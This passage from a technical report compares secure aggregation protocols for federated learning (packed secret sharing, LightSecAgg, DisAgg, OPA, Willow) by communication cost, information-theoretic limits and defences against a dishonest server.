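If helper 4 goes offline, the server still has the totals 4, 2 and 6, which change by −2 and then by 4. The change grows by 6, twice the coefficient of X², so that coefficient is 3. The first change, −2, equals the coefficient of X plus 3·3, so the coefficient of X is −11, or 6 modulo 17. The constant is 4 − 6 − 3 = −5, or 12 modulo 17. The server has therefore recovered both sums, 12 and 6, from three totals.

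Helper 1 learns nothing from A's 8, because every pair of entries is consistent with some random coefficient. But if helpers 1 and 2 collude, they can calculate 4·8 − 13 = 19, which is three times A's first entry plus twice its second. To protect against t colluding helpers, a client needs t random coefficients. A polynomial that also holds ρ entries then has ρ + t coefficients, and the server needs that many answers. The number of entries per polynomial is therefore at most

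ρ = m − (helpers that may go offline) − (helpers that may collude).

A client that packs ρ entries into each polynomial needs L/ρ polynomials for an update of L entries. It sends each of the m helpers one number per polynomial, or mL/ρ numbers in total. Each helper receives nL/ρ numbers from the n clients. If 20% of helpers may go offline and 10% may collude, ρ is at most 0.7m, so each client sends at least about 1.43 numbers per entry.

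The helpers together download everything the clients upload. A larger committee allows a larger ρ, which reduces each helper's load, but mostly by spreading the traffic over more helpers.

### FastSecAgg: every client is a helper

*FastSecAgg* (Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020) uses all n clients as helpers. In its example settings, ρ is 0.2n, up to 10% of clients may collude with the server, and a random 9.5% may drop out. Each client receives nL/(0.2n) = 5L numbers and sends the same amount, regardless of the number of clients.

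For 1,000 clients and 16-bit entries, each number takes at least 26 bits. The upload is therefore at least eight times as large as the plain update, and the client downloads the same amount. With pairwise masks, the upload would be about 1.6 times as large as the plain update. Kadhe and colleagues acknowledge that SecAgg+ sends fewer bytes.

Sharing the update itself reduces the server's computation, which grows with L·log n, compared with L·n² for the original pairwise-mask protocol. To achieve this, clients create their shares with a fast Fourier transform, an efficient way of evaluating a polynomial at many points. They also place zeros among the inputs so that the shares follow a pattern. In an example with 30 clients in a grid, the shares in every row and every column add up to zero. If only one share in a row is missing, the server can calculate it from the others. This may leave only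 one gap in a column, which the server can then fill the same way. The method works with high probability when clients drop out at random, but some combinations of dropouts make it fail.

All clients must stay for three rounds, so they are not one-shot clients. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) also has clients share their inputs with one another, in layers. It reports computation times below 100 milliseconds for clients and server, even with 100 million clients. Its protocol saves the most communication over SecAgg+ when inputs are small, so it helps more with many clients than with long updates.

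### LightSecAgg: sharing masks in advance

Clients can send the long shares earlier if they share something that does not depend on the update. *LightSecAgg* (He and colleagues, 2021) has each client pick a random mask with L entries and send packed shares of it to all the other clients, for example while its model is still training. The client later uploads its update plus the mask. Once the server knows whose uploads have arrived, each remaining client adds up its shares of those clients' masks and sends the total to the server. The server reconstructs the sum of the masks and subtracts it from the sum of the uploads.

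The server reconstructs only one mask, no matter how many clients drop out. Clients can also combine masks from different training iterations, which lets the server aggregate updates that arrive at different times. Pairwise masks do not allow this.

So and colleagues tested the protocol on cloud machines with hardware comparable to smartphones and a measured bandwidth of 320 Mb/s. They used 200 clients and an image model with 1.2 million parameters. The next table gives the total time for one training iteration, including recovery, when clients share their masks before training.

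| Dropouts | SecAgg+, recovery | SecAgg+, total | LightSecAgg, recovery | LightSecAgg, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 379 s | 471 s | 41 s | 145 s |
| 30% | 437 s | 538 s | 41 s | 145 s |
| 50% | 496 s | 608 s | 65 s | 300 s |

In the last row, there was little room for packing because the protocol had to protect against half of the clients colluding while half of them also dropped out. This reduced ρ from 40 to 1, so each client sent about 200 numbers per entry instead of five, and the time for sharing masks rose from 69 to 191 seconds.

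Sharing masks during training reduced the total time at 10% dropouts from 145 to 123 seconds. LightSecAgg was 2.9 times as fast as SecAgg+ on a simulated 4G connection and 4.1 times as fast at 320 Mb/s. These comparisons use SecAgg+ without ACORN's faster unmasking, so LightSecAgg's advantage over a current pairwise-mask protocol is probably much smaller.

### Two servers

The simplest design has two helpers, both servers. Prio, a system for collecting statistics from many devices, works this way. As Patton (2023) explains in *MPC for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, each client splits its value into two shares and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the clients' values.

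Both shares are necessary, so packing is impossible and each server must process nL numbers, which is manageable in a data centre. The client's upload can also be small, because one of the two shares consists only of random numbers and the client can send a short seed in its place. The other share is as long as a masked update. The client sends everything at once and doesn't need to know who else is taking part.

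The disadvantage is that privacy depends entirely on the two servers not colluding, and the result depends on both staying online. The second organisation also has to run a server that can handle every client's full vector. *Heli* reduces that burden with a different cryptographic technique. After a one-time set-up, the second server's work does not depend on the number of clients, so even a non-profit with a small budget could run that server. *PREAMBLE* (2025) reduces the upload with a two-server protocol for vectors whose non-zero entries come in blocks, with communication that grows more slowly than L.

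### DisAgg: a small committee of clients

In DisAgg, the server picks m clients at random as helpers, and the other clients send them packed shares of their updates. This requires neither a second organisation nor shares for every client. A helper adds up other clients' shares and does not contribute an update of its own. Mehmood and colleagues choose m, ρ and the thresholds so that the chance of too many helpers colluding and the chance of too few surviving are each less than one in a trillion.

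In their experiments, they timed all parties' computations on a single machine with a Xeon server processor. They calculated the transfer times from the number of bytes instead of sending the messages over a network, assuming that clients upload at 2 MB/s and download at 20 MB/s, typical speeds for 5G, and that the server has a bandwidth of 25 GB/s. These transfer times leave out the delay that every exchange adds on a real network.

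The largest experiment had 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries, with 10% of clients colluding and 10% dropping out. DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. Each protocol used its fastest committee size tested, which was 830 helpers for DisAgg and 461 for OPA.

| Stage | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Client communication (calculated) | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Helper communication (calculated) | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
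| Client computation | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Helper computation | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Server computation | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg spends twice as long on communication as OPA, so its whole advantage comes from computation. The 3.7 seconds for helper communication looks too low. With ρ = 500 and 16 bytes per number, the formula used for helper downloads gives 320 MB per helper, which takes 16 seconds at 20 MB/s. Using 16 seconds instead of 3.7, DisAgg would take about 78 seconds and be 3.8 times as fast as OPA.

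Most of the difference comes from OPA's server. It computes only one mask, a task that took a client less than 28 seconds, so it probably spent most of the 211 seconds adding up masked updates. A data centre can divide these additions among many processors. Without the server's computation, DisAgg would be only 1.5 times as fast as OPA.

The version of OPA that Mehmood and colleagues tested has slow set-up and client computation because it creates its masks from a large table. They did not test Willow or the polynomial version of OPA, whose masks take far less work to create. Their results are good evidence that sharing updates can be faster than using table-based masks, but not that it is faster than using key-homomorphic masks in general.

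### Shorter updates and other protocols

Mehmood and colleagues also compared DisAgg with SecAgg+, LightSecAgg and OPA for up to 10,000 clients. DisAgg was the fastest of the four, and its total time grew least as clients were added. It was 10% faster than OPA for 1,000 entries and 3.2 times as fast for 10,000. Preparing masks during training barely sped up SecAgg+ and LightSecAgg, because other stages took most of the time. In the conference abstract, Mehmood and colleagues more cautiously report that DisAgg is at least 1.9 times as fast as OPA with up to 50,000 clients and 10,000 entries.

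In tests that trained real models, one iteration with DistilBERT, a small language model with 297,000 trainable parameters in this test, took 74 seconds without protection, 76 with DisAgg and 362 with OPA. For an image model with 266,000 parameters, the times were 161, 193 and 468 seconds.

The 3% overhead for DistilBERT is too small to interpret. DisAgg's clients needed less computing time than unprotected clients, which must be due to random variation. The difference in communication time is clearer, as DisAgg's clients took 11 times as long as unprotected ones for both models. Mehmood and colleagues left OPA out of a test with 1.1 million parameters because it needed too much memory. OPA's table alone would have taken about 36 GB.

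Results for still larger settings are projections from cost formulas. For up to a million clients and a million entries, Mehmood and colleagues expect DisAgg to be 3.1 to 29.8 times as fast as OPA if each protocol uses its best committee size. These projections assume that 10% of clients collude and 20% drop out. They also depend heavily on how many entries are packed into each polynomial. With the smallest possible committees and one entry per polynomial, DisAgg is projected to be 0.03 to 2.15 times as fast as OPA, so it could be more than 30 times slower. With 16 entries per polynomial, the range is 0.5 to 3.9.

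### Can phones serve as helpers?

With a million clients and a million entries, the fastest projected committee has 1,607 helpers, and each would download more than 12 GB in every training iteration. At 20 MB/s, downloading 12 GB would take ten minutes, and it could use up a phone's monthly data allowance. OPA's helpers would download about 32 MB.

The 12 GB figure is too low. It is based on packing 1,331 entries into each polynomial, which would require the server to receive more than 1,331 answers. If 20% of the 1,607 helpers drop out, only 1,286 are left to answer. A committee of 1,607 could pack at most about 1,125 entries per polynomial, which raises the download to at least 14 GB.

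Mehmood and colleagues calculate that a larger committee could reduce the download to about 269 MB while keeping DisAgg three times as fast as OPA. That download implies about 59,500 entries per polynomial. At the assumed rates of dropout and collusion, the committee would need at least 85,000 members, or one in twelve clients. Each download would be smaller, but a phone would be a helper in 8.5% of the iterations it joined instead of 0.16%, so its average load over many iterations would hardly change.

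In a measured example with 10,000 clients and 10,000 entries, 220 helpers each downloaded 16 MB, and DisAgg was three times as fast as OPA. With 551 helpers, each helper's download fell to 5.2 MB, but DisAgg was only 1.18 times as fast as OPA.

Using fewer bits per number would reduce communication without enlarging the committee. Mehmood and colleagues use 128 bits for every number in a share and suggest packing two 32-bit parameters into each, which would halve the download. Shamir sharing does not need such large numbers to be secure. The modulus only has to exceed the largest possible sum and leave enough distinct points for the helpers. For a million clients and 16-bit entries, 36 bits are enough, which would shrink the 269 MB to about 76 MB and the 12 GB to 3.4 GB.

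Phones also differ in connection speed. When 40% of clients had 4G and the rest 5G, DisAgg was 10–30% faster than OPA. When the 40% had 3G instead, DisAgg was 20–30% slower, because the server had to wait for helpers to download their shares. Mehmood and colleagues propose treating 3G clients as dropouts, which means the operator loses their data. In a training test in which 10% of clients had 3G, dropping them made DisAgg 1.37 times as fast as OPA after 30 iterations but lowered accuracy by about 1.5%.

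Dahl, Pastro and Poumeyrol, in *Private Data Aggregation on a Budget*, designed an aggregation protocol assuming that phones and web browsers may be weak and are not always online. DisAgg's ordinary clients fit that description, but its helpers must stay online for another round and download far more than anyone else. Phones can reasonably do this for updates with tens of thousands of entries. With a million entries and a million clients, the helpers should be well-connected machines.

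Institutions are better suited to being helpers. Suppose 50 hospitals train a model with a million 16-bit entries, and 20 of them act as helpers. Five of the helpers may go offline and five may collude. Then ρ is 10, and each number takes 22 bits. Every hospital uploads 5.5 MB instead of 2 MB, and each helper downloads less than 14 MB.

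## Must fewer rounds cost more bytes? What has been proved

Limiting each client to a single message adds little to a long upload in Willow but a lot in Hyb-Agg. The extra bytes might therefore come from particular designs rather than a fundamental limit. Information theorists have studied this question by calculating the least that any protocol must send.

They measure communication as a rate, the number of symbols sent per symbol of the sum. A symbol is a number large enough to hold one entry of the sum, so at rate 1 a client sends as many symbols as its update has entries. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, each symbol takes 26 bits, so rate 1 corresponds to an expansion factor of 1.625.

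The rate theorems below require perfect secrecy. The server and the clients that collude with it must learn nothing beyond the sum and their own inputs, even with unlimited computing power. The theorems also assume that everyone is semi-honest.

### The shortest possible messages when clients drop out

Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, consider a server and n clients. At least U clients respond in each round, and at most T collude with the server. A single round cannot work because of the residual attack, so they allow two. Clients send a first message, the server announces whose messages have arrived, and those clients send a second message. For each symbol of the sum, every client must send at least

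1 symbol in the first round and 1/(U − T) symbols in the second.

Zhao and Sun also constructed a protocol that reaches both limits at once. The limits do not depend on the total number of clients.

For example, suppose A, B and C hold 5, 7 and 2 and calculate modulo 17. At least two of them respond, and one may collude with the server. Their masks are 4, 9 and 1, so their first messages are 9, 16 and 3, but C's message does not arrive. The server adds 9 and 16 to get 25, which is 8 modulo 17. It then needs the sum of A's and B's masks, which is 13.

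Before the protocol began, a trusted dealer gave A and B each a Shamir share of this 13. The shares are the values of 13 + 3X modulo 17 at X = 1 and X = 2, which are 16 and 2. A and B send them to the server, which computes 2·16 − 2 = 30, or 13 modulo 17. The server then subtracts 13 from 8 and gets −5, or 12 modulo 17, which is the sum of 5 and 7.

Here U − T is 1, so the second message is as long as the first. If no client could collude, the shares would not have to hide anything from their holders. If each update had two entries, A could then send the first entry of the summed mask and B the second, so each second message would be half as long as the update.

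The second message becomes very short in larger groups. With 1,000 clients, of which at least 700 respond and at most 200 collude, the second message is 1/500 of the length of the update. For an update of 2^20 entries, the first message is 3.4 MB and the second is 2,098 numbers, or 6.8 KB.

A client's first message has to contain its whole update, because the client may drop out after sending it and nobody else knows the update. In the second round, secrecy requires that the first messages and any T of the second messages reveal nothing about the sum of a given group, so the remaining U − T second messages must together supply all L symbols.

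If U is no larger than T, no protocol of this kind can work. The colluding clients could compute their own second messages for a different group of survivors, and the server could use those messages to decode another sum. The original pairwise-mask protocol, with its threshold of t clients, works up to this limit.

More rounds could hardly reduce the upload further. Every client must still send its update, so its total rate cannot fall below 1, and two rounds already achieve 1.002 in the example with 1,000 clients.

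These limits assume that every possible update is equally likely. If the server knows more about the updates, clients can sometimes send less. Zhao and Sun give an example with two clients whose inputs can each take only three values. The clients calculate modulo 11 but need to send only numbers modulo 7.

Two papers from 2026 extend the result to other networks. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* removes the server, so the clients compute the sum among themselves. The minimum rates are then 1 and 1/(U − T − 1), almost the same as with a server.

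*On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion Resilience* (2026) studies clients that reach the server through relays. If at least U₀ relays respond, each with at least V₀ clients, and T clients collude, the minimum rate of a client's second message is V₀/(U₀V₀ − T). With 8 relays, 80 clients per relay and 240 colluding clients, that rate is 0.2, compared with 0.0025 if the same 640 clients contacted the server directly. The network's structure can therefore affect the size of the second message far more than the number of clients does, although the first message still has rate 1.

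### The cost of preparing the masks

Zhao and Sun assume a dealer distributes the masks and shares, and they do not count this communication. In their construction, each client also stores a separate share for every group of survivors it might belong to. With only 20 clients, of which at least 14 respond and at most 4 collude, each client would store about 4,400 symbols per entry of its update. The minimum storage needed is still unknown in general.

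LightSecAgg's clients avoid this by sharing each mask separately and later adding up the shares of the survivors' masks. In the same example, each client would store about three symbols per entry. But each client would also have to send shares to the others, which would take about two symbols per entry.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, counted this preparation for the case without dropouts. There is no dealer, so clients generate random keys and send them to one another before they use their updates. Each client then sends one masked update to the server. For every symbol of the sum, the clients together must exchange at least

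n(n − 1)/(n − T)

symbols of keys and upload n symbols of masked updates. With 1,000 clients, of which 333 may collude, that is about 1.5 symbols of keys and one symbol of masked update per client.

The amount of key material needed rises with T because the colluding clients have some of the keys that protect the others. Without collusion, n − 1 random symbols are enough to hide everything about n inputs except their sum. Colluding clients have a fraction T/n of the key material that each honest client uses, so the clients need n/(n − T) times as much.

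### What more interaction can save

Clients might be able to send less if they could exchange messages that depend on their updates. *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* (Sun, 2026) allows any number of such exchanges. Every pair of parties has a secure connection, the parties start with no shared randomness, and one of them computes the sum. The parties must send a total of at least n(n − 1)/(n − T) symbols per symbol of the sum, this time including the messages that carry their inputs.

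The proof starts from the requirement that, if T parties collude, the inputs of the n − T honest parties must remain secret apart from their sum. This leaves n − T − 1 symbols of uncertainty for each vector entry. The colluding parties see every message they send or receive, so only messages between honest parties can carry this uncertainty.

With five parties and two colluders, the three connections between honest parties have to carry two symbols in total, an average of 2/3 of a symbol each. Any two parties might be the colluders, so the same average applies to all ten connections, which together have to carry 20/3 symbols.

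Sun showed that three rounds are enough to reach the limit whenever at least one party may collude. These are one-way steps, so they are shorter than the rounds counted elsewhere in this report. With five parties, the protocol handles three entries at a time:

1. Parties 1 and 2 generate random shares that add up to zero and distribute them, which takes 8 symbols. Each party combines its shares into a mask for each of its three entries.
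2. Parties send their masked first entries to party 3, their second entries to party 4 and their third entries to party 5. Party 5, which computes the sum, keeps its own entries.
3. Parties 3 and 4 add up what they have and send the results to party 5. It adds its own masked entries, and all the masks cancel.

The second and third steps take 12 symbols. The total is therefore 20 symbols for three entries, exactly the minimum.

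Sun also covers a server that has no input and may collude with up to T clients. The clients still have to exchange n(n − 1)/(n − T) symbols among themselves, but the server needs to receive only one symbol. The clients can run the same protocol and have one of them forward the sum to the server, which adds a fourth step.

This saves n − 1 symbols compared with the protocol of Yi and colleagues, in which every client uploads its own masked update. The next table gives the fewest symbols per entry that each of 1,000 clients must send on average.

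| Colluding clients | Exchange keys, then upload once | Any interaction between clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 333 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 998 | 500.5 | 499.5 |

This is the clearest proof that more interaction can reduce communication. With 333 colluding clients, total communication falls by 40%. The saving is never much more than one symbol per client per entry, so it matters less when many clients may collude.

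Neither theorem allows dropouts. In the five-party example, if a party left after the first step, the others would lack part of the masks, and losing party 3 would prevent them from computing the first sum. If the clients were 1,000 phones, the server would also have to relay about 1,500 symbols per entry, even though it needs only one of them for the result.

### Why practical protocols can send less

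Practical protocols avoid most of this overhead because they replace long random masks with short seeds. For 1,000 clients, 2^20 entries and 333 colluders, the limit that Yi and colleagues proved requires each client to send about 5.1 MB of keys on average. In the pairwise-mask protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, keys and shares take about 0.22 MB per client in both directions, including everything needed to handle dropouts.

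Using seeds makes security depend on a computational assumption, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed. Zhao and Sun point out that replacing the random numbers in their own protocol with pseudorandom ones would give this weaker security against semi-honest parties.

Seeds also remove the advantage of Sun's extra steps. If the clients send seeds instead of long random shares, the five-party protocol needs only the 12 symbols that carry masked entries and partial sums. In general, that is n − 1 symbols per entry, plus one for the server. Exchanging seeds and uploading once also takes n symbols per entry. For long updates, both approaches send practically the same amount of data, but uploading once requires fewer steps.

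The first message still cannot be shorter than the update, because that limit comes from the need to compute the correct sum, not from secrecy. The second message can be shorter than the perfect-secrecy limit. In the last round of the original pairwise-mask protocol, each of 1,000 clients sends about 32 KB of shares, however long the update is. This is more than the perfect-secrecy minimum of 6.8 KB in the earlier example with 2^20 entries. But with a billion entries, that minimum would be 6.5 MB, about 200 times the size of the shares.

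The protocol of Yi and colleagues may still reduce computation. It also works with pairwise keys from Diffie–Hellman key agreement, but each key is much shorter than the update. With 1,000 clients and 333 colluders, a client would generate about three pseudorandom numbers per entry, compared with 999 when every pair shares a full-length mask. The client would still have to multiply and add about 999 numbers per entry to build its mask, so the total saving is uncertain. The protocol also cannot recover from dropouts.

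### Willow's impossibility theorem

Bell-Clark and colleagues proved that if clients upload independently and the helper committee's work grows more slowly than L, as in Willow, a protocol cannot meet a particularly strict definition of security in the standard model, in which proofs cannot treat hash functions as perfectly random. This holds even if the server is semi-honest, as long as the attacker can see the server's data and control some clients and helpers.

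The definition compares the protocol with an ideal world in which a trusted party collects the inputs and gives the server only the sum. To prove security, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that has only the information from the ideal world but produces messages that look like the real protocol's. If the simulator succeeds, the real messages cannot reveal more than the sum.

The definition also requires "non-selective abort", under which an attacker may stop the protocol but must decide to do so before seeing the result. The simulator therefore has to produce the honest clients' masked updates before it learns the sum, and later a helper message that makes the server decode the correct sum from those updates.

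A counting argument shows why this is difficult. If an update has ten million entries and each entry of the sum takes 26 bits, there are 2^260,000,000 possible sums. A 100 KB helper message has only about 2^800,000 possible values, so once the masked updates are fixed, it can lead to only a tiny fraction of those sums.

The random-oracle model avoids this problem by treating a hash function as a public source of random answers, which the simulator can choose as long as nobody has asked for them yet. The simulator can therefore send the masked updates first and later choose hash values that fit the sum. Bell-Clark and colleagues used this model to prove that their protocol against malicious servers meets the strict definition.

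Real hash functions are fixed algorithms, so a proof in this model does not fully guarantee security in practice. Cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure in the model but insecure with any real hash function. Many widely used protocols nevertheless rely on such proofs.

Bell-Clark and colleagues also offer a version that is secure in the standard model under a weaker definition of security. This definition lets the attacker see an encryption of the honest clients' sum before choosing the inputs of the clients it controls. The attacker must still decide, before it receives the decryption key, whether to stop the protocol.

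Under the theorem, an operator who insisted on the strict definition in the standard model could still keep clients independent of one another, but the helpers' work would have to grow with L. The theorem is not an attack on Willow, and it does not require clients to upload more.

### Is there a general trade-off?

For long updates, clients can send fewer messages without uploading much more data. In Willow, each client sends a single message, at a rate of about 1.04 for ten million 16-bit entries and 1,000 clients. No protocol can go below a rate of 1 for arbitrary updates, so additional client rounds could reduce the upload by at most about 4%. This result depends on lattice assumptions and a trustworthy committee.

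The theorems are of little use for short updates, because rates describe what happens as L grows and so leave out keys and shares of fixed length. For an update with a thousand entries, Willow's upload is more than five times as large as that of a pairwise-mask protocol, but no theorem shows that sending a single message requires an upload this large.

There is also no exact limit yet for the situation phones face, in which clients can drop out, no dealer provides randomness, and security may rest on computational assumptions. Zhao and Sun's theorem covers dropouts but not the cost of preparing the masks, while Sun and Yi and colleagues count that cost but exclude dropouts.

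## What protection against a dishonest server adds to each design

The rate theorems and many published cost figures assume that the server follows the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the semi-honest version of their protocol, so their expansion factor of 1.73 excludes the signatures, key registry and extra round needed to protect against a malicious server. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also state OPA's cost formulas for semi-honest security. But Ma and colleagues compared versions of Flamingo and SecAgg+ that both withstand a malicious server, so Flamingo's figures are not directly comparable with those for the other two protocols.

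### Telling clients different things

With pairwise masks, the server can read a client's update if it gets t shares of the client's self-mask seed and t shares of its masking key. For each peer, an honest client releases only one of the two types of share, depending on whether the server reports that peer as online or offline.

Suppose clients A, B, C and D share their secrets so that any two clients can recover them. The server tells A and B that A is online, and tells C and D that A has dropped out. A and B return shares of A's seed, while C and D return shares of A's masking key. The server now has two shares of each secret, so it can remove every mask from A's vector.

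A threshold of three would stop this attack, because the server would need six answers and there are only four clients. More generally, if c clients collude with the server and give it both kinds of share, the counting argument for OPA's helpers applies here too and gives the condition

t > (n + c)/2.

To withstand collusion by just under a third of the n clients, the threshold t must be more than two-thirds of n, so fewer than a third of the clients can drop out.

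But a high threshold is not enough. Suppose there are five honest clients, any three of which can recover a secret, and the server gives each a different list of dropouts:

| Client | Clients the server reports as offline |
|---|---|
| A | C, D |
| B | E |
| C | D, E |
| D | C, E |
| E | C, D |

Every client sees at least three survivors, including itself, so none of them notices anything wrong. For each of C, D and E, three clients release shares of its masking key. All five clients release shares of A's and B's seeds. The server can therefore compute the sum of only A's and B's inputs. With 1,000 honest clients and a threshold of 501, the same attack could reduce the sum to four inputs.

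Bonawitz and colleagues add a consistency check between the upload and the unmasking to stop the server from giving clients different lists of survivors. The server sends each client a list, and the client signs it. Before releasing any shares, a client must see at least t valid signatures on the list it signed. Honest clients sign only one list, so under the threshold rule two different lists cannot both collect t signatures. Every sum then includes at least t − c honest clients.

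The signatures are useful only if clients know which keys are genuine. Otherwise the server could impersonate every client but one, receive all the shares of that client's two secrets and reconstruct them. This Sybil attack is another reason for a trusted key registry.

Bonawitz and colleagues say that these protections increase the costs only slightly. With 64-byte signatures and 1,024 clients, each client would download about 65 KB of signatures on public keys and another 65 KB of signatures on the list of survivors. That doubles its download of keys and shares, but for an update of 2^20 16-bit entries it raises the expansion factor only from 1.73 to 1.79. The signatures do not get longer as the update grows.

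### Attacks on single-message designs

A client that leaves after uploading cannot sign a list of survivors, so the helpers must stop the server from misusing the client's message. In Willow, that message contains a masked update and the mask's key, which is encrypted to the helper committee. Bell-Clark and colleagues describe three ways to attack it.

The server could ask the committee to decrypt a "sum" that contains only one client's key. It could also replay a contribution by adding it many times. If the inputs are 5, 7 and 2 and the server adds the third one 100 times, it gets 212 and can read the third input, 2, from the hundreds place.

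The third attack uses correlated ciphertexts. It works even if the server follows the protocol, as long as the attacker can see the server's data and controls one client. Suppose A and B have uploaded encryptions of their keys, 6 and 9. The attacker's client adds these ciphertexts, negates the result and uploads it as its own encrypted key. This adds −15 to the sum, although the attacker doesn't know that number. When C uploads an encryption of its key, 4, the committee decrypts 6 + 9 − 15 + 4 = 4, which is C's key.

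Other single-message designs face similar attacks. With threshold homomorphic encryption, the server could ask the helpers to decrypt one client's ciphertext. In designs that share full-length vectors, it could ask different helpers for sums over different sets of clients. For example, in LightSecAgg's tests with 200 clients, half of them colluding, and with 40 entries per polynomial, the server needs 140 answers per sum. Colluders can supply 100 of these, so the server needs only 40 honest answers, and the 100 honest clients could supply enough for two different sums. As Bell-Clark and colleagues point out, LightSecAgg and FastSecAgg assume a semi-honest server, so the times reported for these designs do not include any time for protection against such attacks.

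### Proving knowledge of the key

Willow stops the correlated-ciphertext attack with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a client knows the key it encrypted without revealing anything about it. The attacker's client cannot produce this proof for −15 because it does not know that number.

The proof concerns only the short key, so the work it requires does not depend on L. A client needs up to 1.8 seconds to create it and the server up to 407 milliseconds to check it. For updates of 100,000 entries, checking the proof takes about 9,000 times as long as adding the client's contribution to the total, and for ten million entries about 120 times as long.

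Willow's server looks slow next to others because of these checks. Bell-Clark and colleagues put server time at 2.5 milliseconds per client for Flamingo and 0.25 milliseconds for LERNA. But Willow's clients do not wait for one another, so the server can check proofs as they arrive. If ten clients report every second, four processor cores are almost enough to keep up. Bell-Clark and colleagues also expect large savings from checking proofs in batches, which they did not implement.

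They estimate that aggregating updates of ten million entries from a million clients would cost less than 50 US cents. Checking a million proofs takes about 113 processor-hours, which costs 45 cents at the 2024 price they use (0.4 cents per hour). Adding the updates takes less than one more hour. The estimate therefore covers the server's computing time, but not the cost of receiving roughly 40 TB of uploads or of having anyone else repeat the checks.

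The committee needs similar proofs when it creates its encryption key, which is the sum of the helpers' public keys. A corrupt helper could wait until it has seen the others' keys, subtract them from a key of its own and submit the result. The sum would then equal the corrupt helper's own key, so that helper could decrypt messages alone. To prevent this, each helper proves during set-up that it knows its private key, which takes up to 1.7 seconds. Helpers also prove that they decrypted correctly, so that a corrupt one cannot see the result and then decide whether to spoil it.

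### Willow's public verification tree

A proof of knowledge does not prevent the server from leaving clients out or counting one several times. For that, Willow adds a group of verifiers, who may be the same parties as the helpers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each client ties its proof to an identification number, so the server cannot reuse the proof under another number.
2. The server makes a commitment to each encrypted key, a short value that fixes the key without containing it. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum.
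3. The server arranges the commitments and proofs as the leaves of a binary tree. Every node above them holds the sum of the two commitments below it, so the top node is a commitment to the sum of all the encrypted keys.
4. The verifiers check the proofs, the additions and that no number appears twice. They then sign the sum, and the helpers decrypt only what the verifiers have signed.

The tree contains no private data, so anyone can inspect it. It takes about 1.5 KB per client because it holds short commitments instead of the encrypted keys, which can be hundreds of kilobytes long. The verifiers never handle the updates, so their work does not depend on L either.

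The verifiers' work depends on the number of clients. Willow can divide this work by splitting the verifiers into groups and giving each group a section of the tree. If 1,000 verifiers in groups of 50 checked the contributions of a million clients, each verifier would have to download 75 MB and spend more than five and a half hours checking 50,000 proofs one at a time. That may be acceptable for a server, but not for a phone.

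Bell-Clark and colleagues also offer a less demanding version in which verifiers check sections at random. If the honest verifiers together make s checks of w leaves each, a server that cheats on one of n leaves escapes with probability

(1 − w/n)^s ≤ e^(−ws/n).

To catch a dishonest server with 70% probability, the honest verifiers together must check about 1.2 leaves per client. If 500 of the 1,000 verifiers are honest, each of them must check 2,400 leaves, which takes 3.6 MB of communication and about 16 minutes of computation. This may be enough to deter a company that fears for its reputation, but a company that accepts the risk would still go undetected 30% of the time.

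Protection against a malicious server also adds rounds for the committee, but none for ordinary clients. Before any client uploads, the committee's set-up takes two rounds instead of one. After the uploads, the helpers need three rounds instead of two to decrypt the summed key, and the verifiers' signatures take another exchange.

WillowFold removes most of the verifiers' work. Hafezi and colleagues use proof-carrying data, in which each new proof also confirms that the previous ones were valid. The server can add contributions and update the proof as they arrive, and the committee checks only the final proof. With 8 million clients, that proof is smaller than 60 KB and takes less than a second to check, whereas Willow's tree would take about 12 GB. The committee's work grows with the logarithm of the number of clients, but the server still has to process every contribution and produce the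 proof.

The server also needs to store only a 4-byte identification number for each client instead of 1.5 KB, which makes it easier to spread the work over many machines. Hafezi and colleagues also close a gap in Willow's security proof. An attacker who has seen other clients' proofs must not be able to turn them into a valid proof for a key it does not know. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs do not guarantee this, so the correlated-ciphertext attack might still have been possible.

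### What OPA's thresholds do and do not replace

OPA applies the same threshold rule to its helpers, so the server cannot obtain two sums. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou present this as an alternative to having the helpers sign a common list, and it saves a round.

Requiring all helpers to answer about the same set of clients does not remove the need for signatures. A malicious server could still replace the key shares of every client but one with encrypted zeros. The helpers would all answer about the same set, but the keys would add up to the remaining client's key. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou therefore say that every client must sign its messages, which requires a registry of all clients' keys.

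OPA also needs another mask for its security proof. The server can choose which clients to include after it has seen their masked updates, which causes the same difficulty for a simulator as in Willow. Each client therefore adds a mask that it derives by hashing a random seed. It shares this seed among the helpers, who send the server the shares for every included client.

With 50 helpers, the shares add 800 bytes to a client's upload, and 64-byte signatures would add about 3 KB. With 1,000 clients, each helper sends the server another 16 KB, on top of the 1 or 2 KB it sent before. The amount of added data doesn't depend on L, but the added computation does, because the server has to expand each client's seed into a full-length mask, as it does to remove self-masks in the pairwise protocol. For 1,000 clients and 2^20 entries of 53 bits, this takes 7 GB of hash output. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou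 list reconstructing the seeds as added work, but not expanding them.

They also discuss an attack that leaves the encryption intact, in which a malicious server sends the victim the real model and everyone else a rigged one that cancels the effect of their training. The sum would then reveal the victim's update. In OPA, clients can prevent this with negligible overhead by hashing the model they received and using the hash to alter the public table from which they compute their masks. If clients have different models, their masks no longer combine correctly and the server cannot recover the sum.

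### Invented clients

Willow has no registry of clients, which makes it easy for new ones to join but leaves it open to Sybil attacks. The server could invent 999 clients, choose their inputs, give each a valid key and proof, and add one real client. The verifiers would find 1,000 distinct contributions and approve the sum. The server could then subtract the 999 inputs it chose to recover the real client's input.

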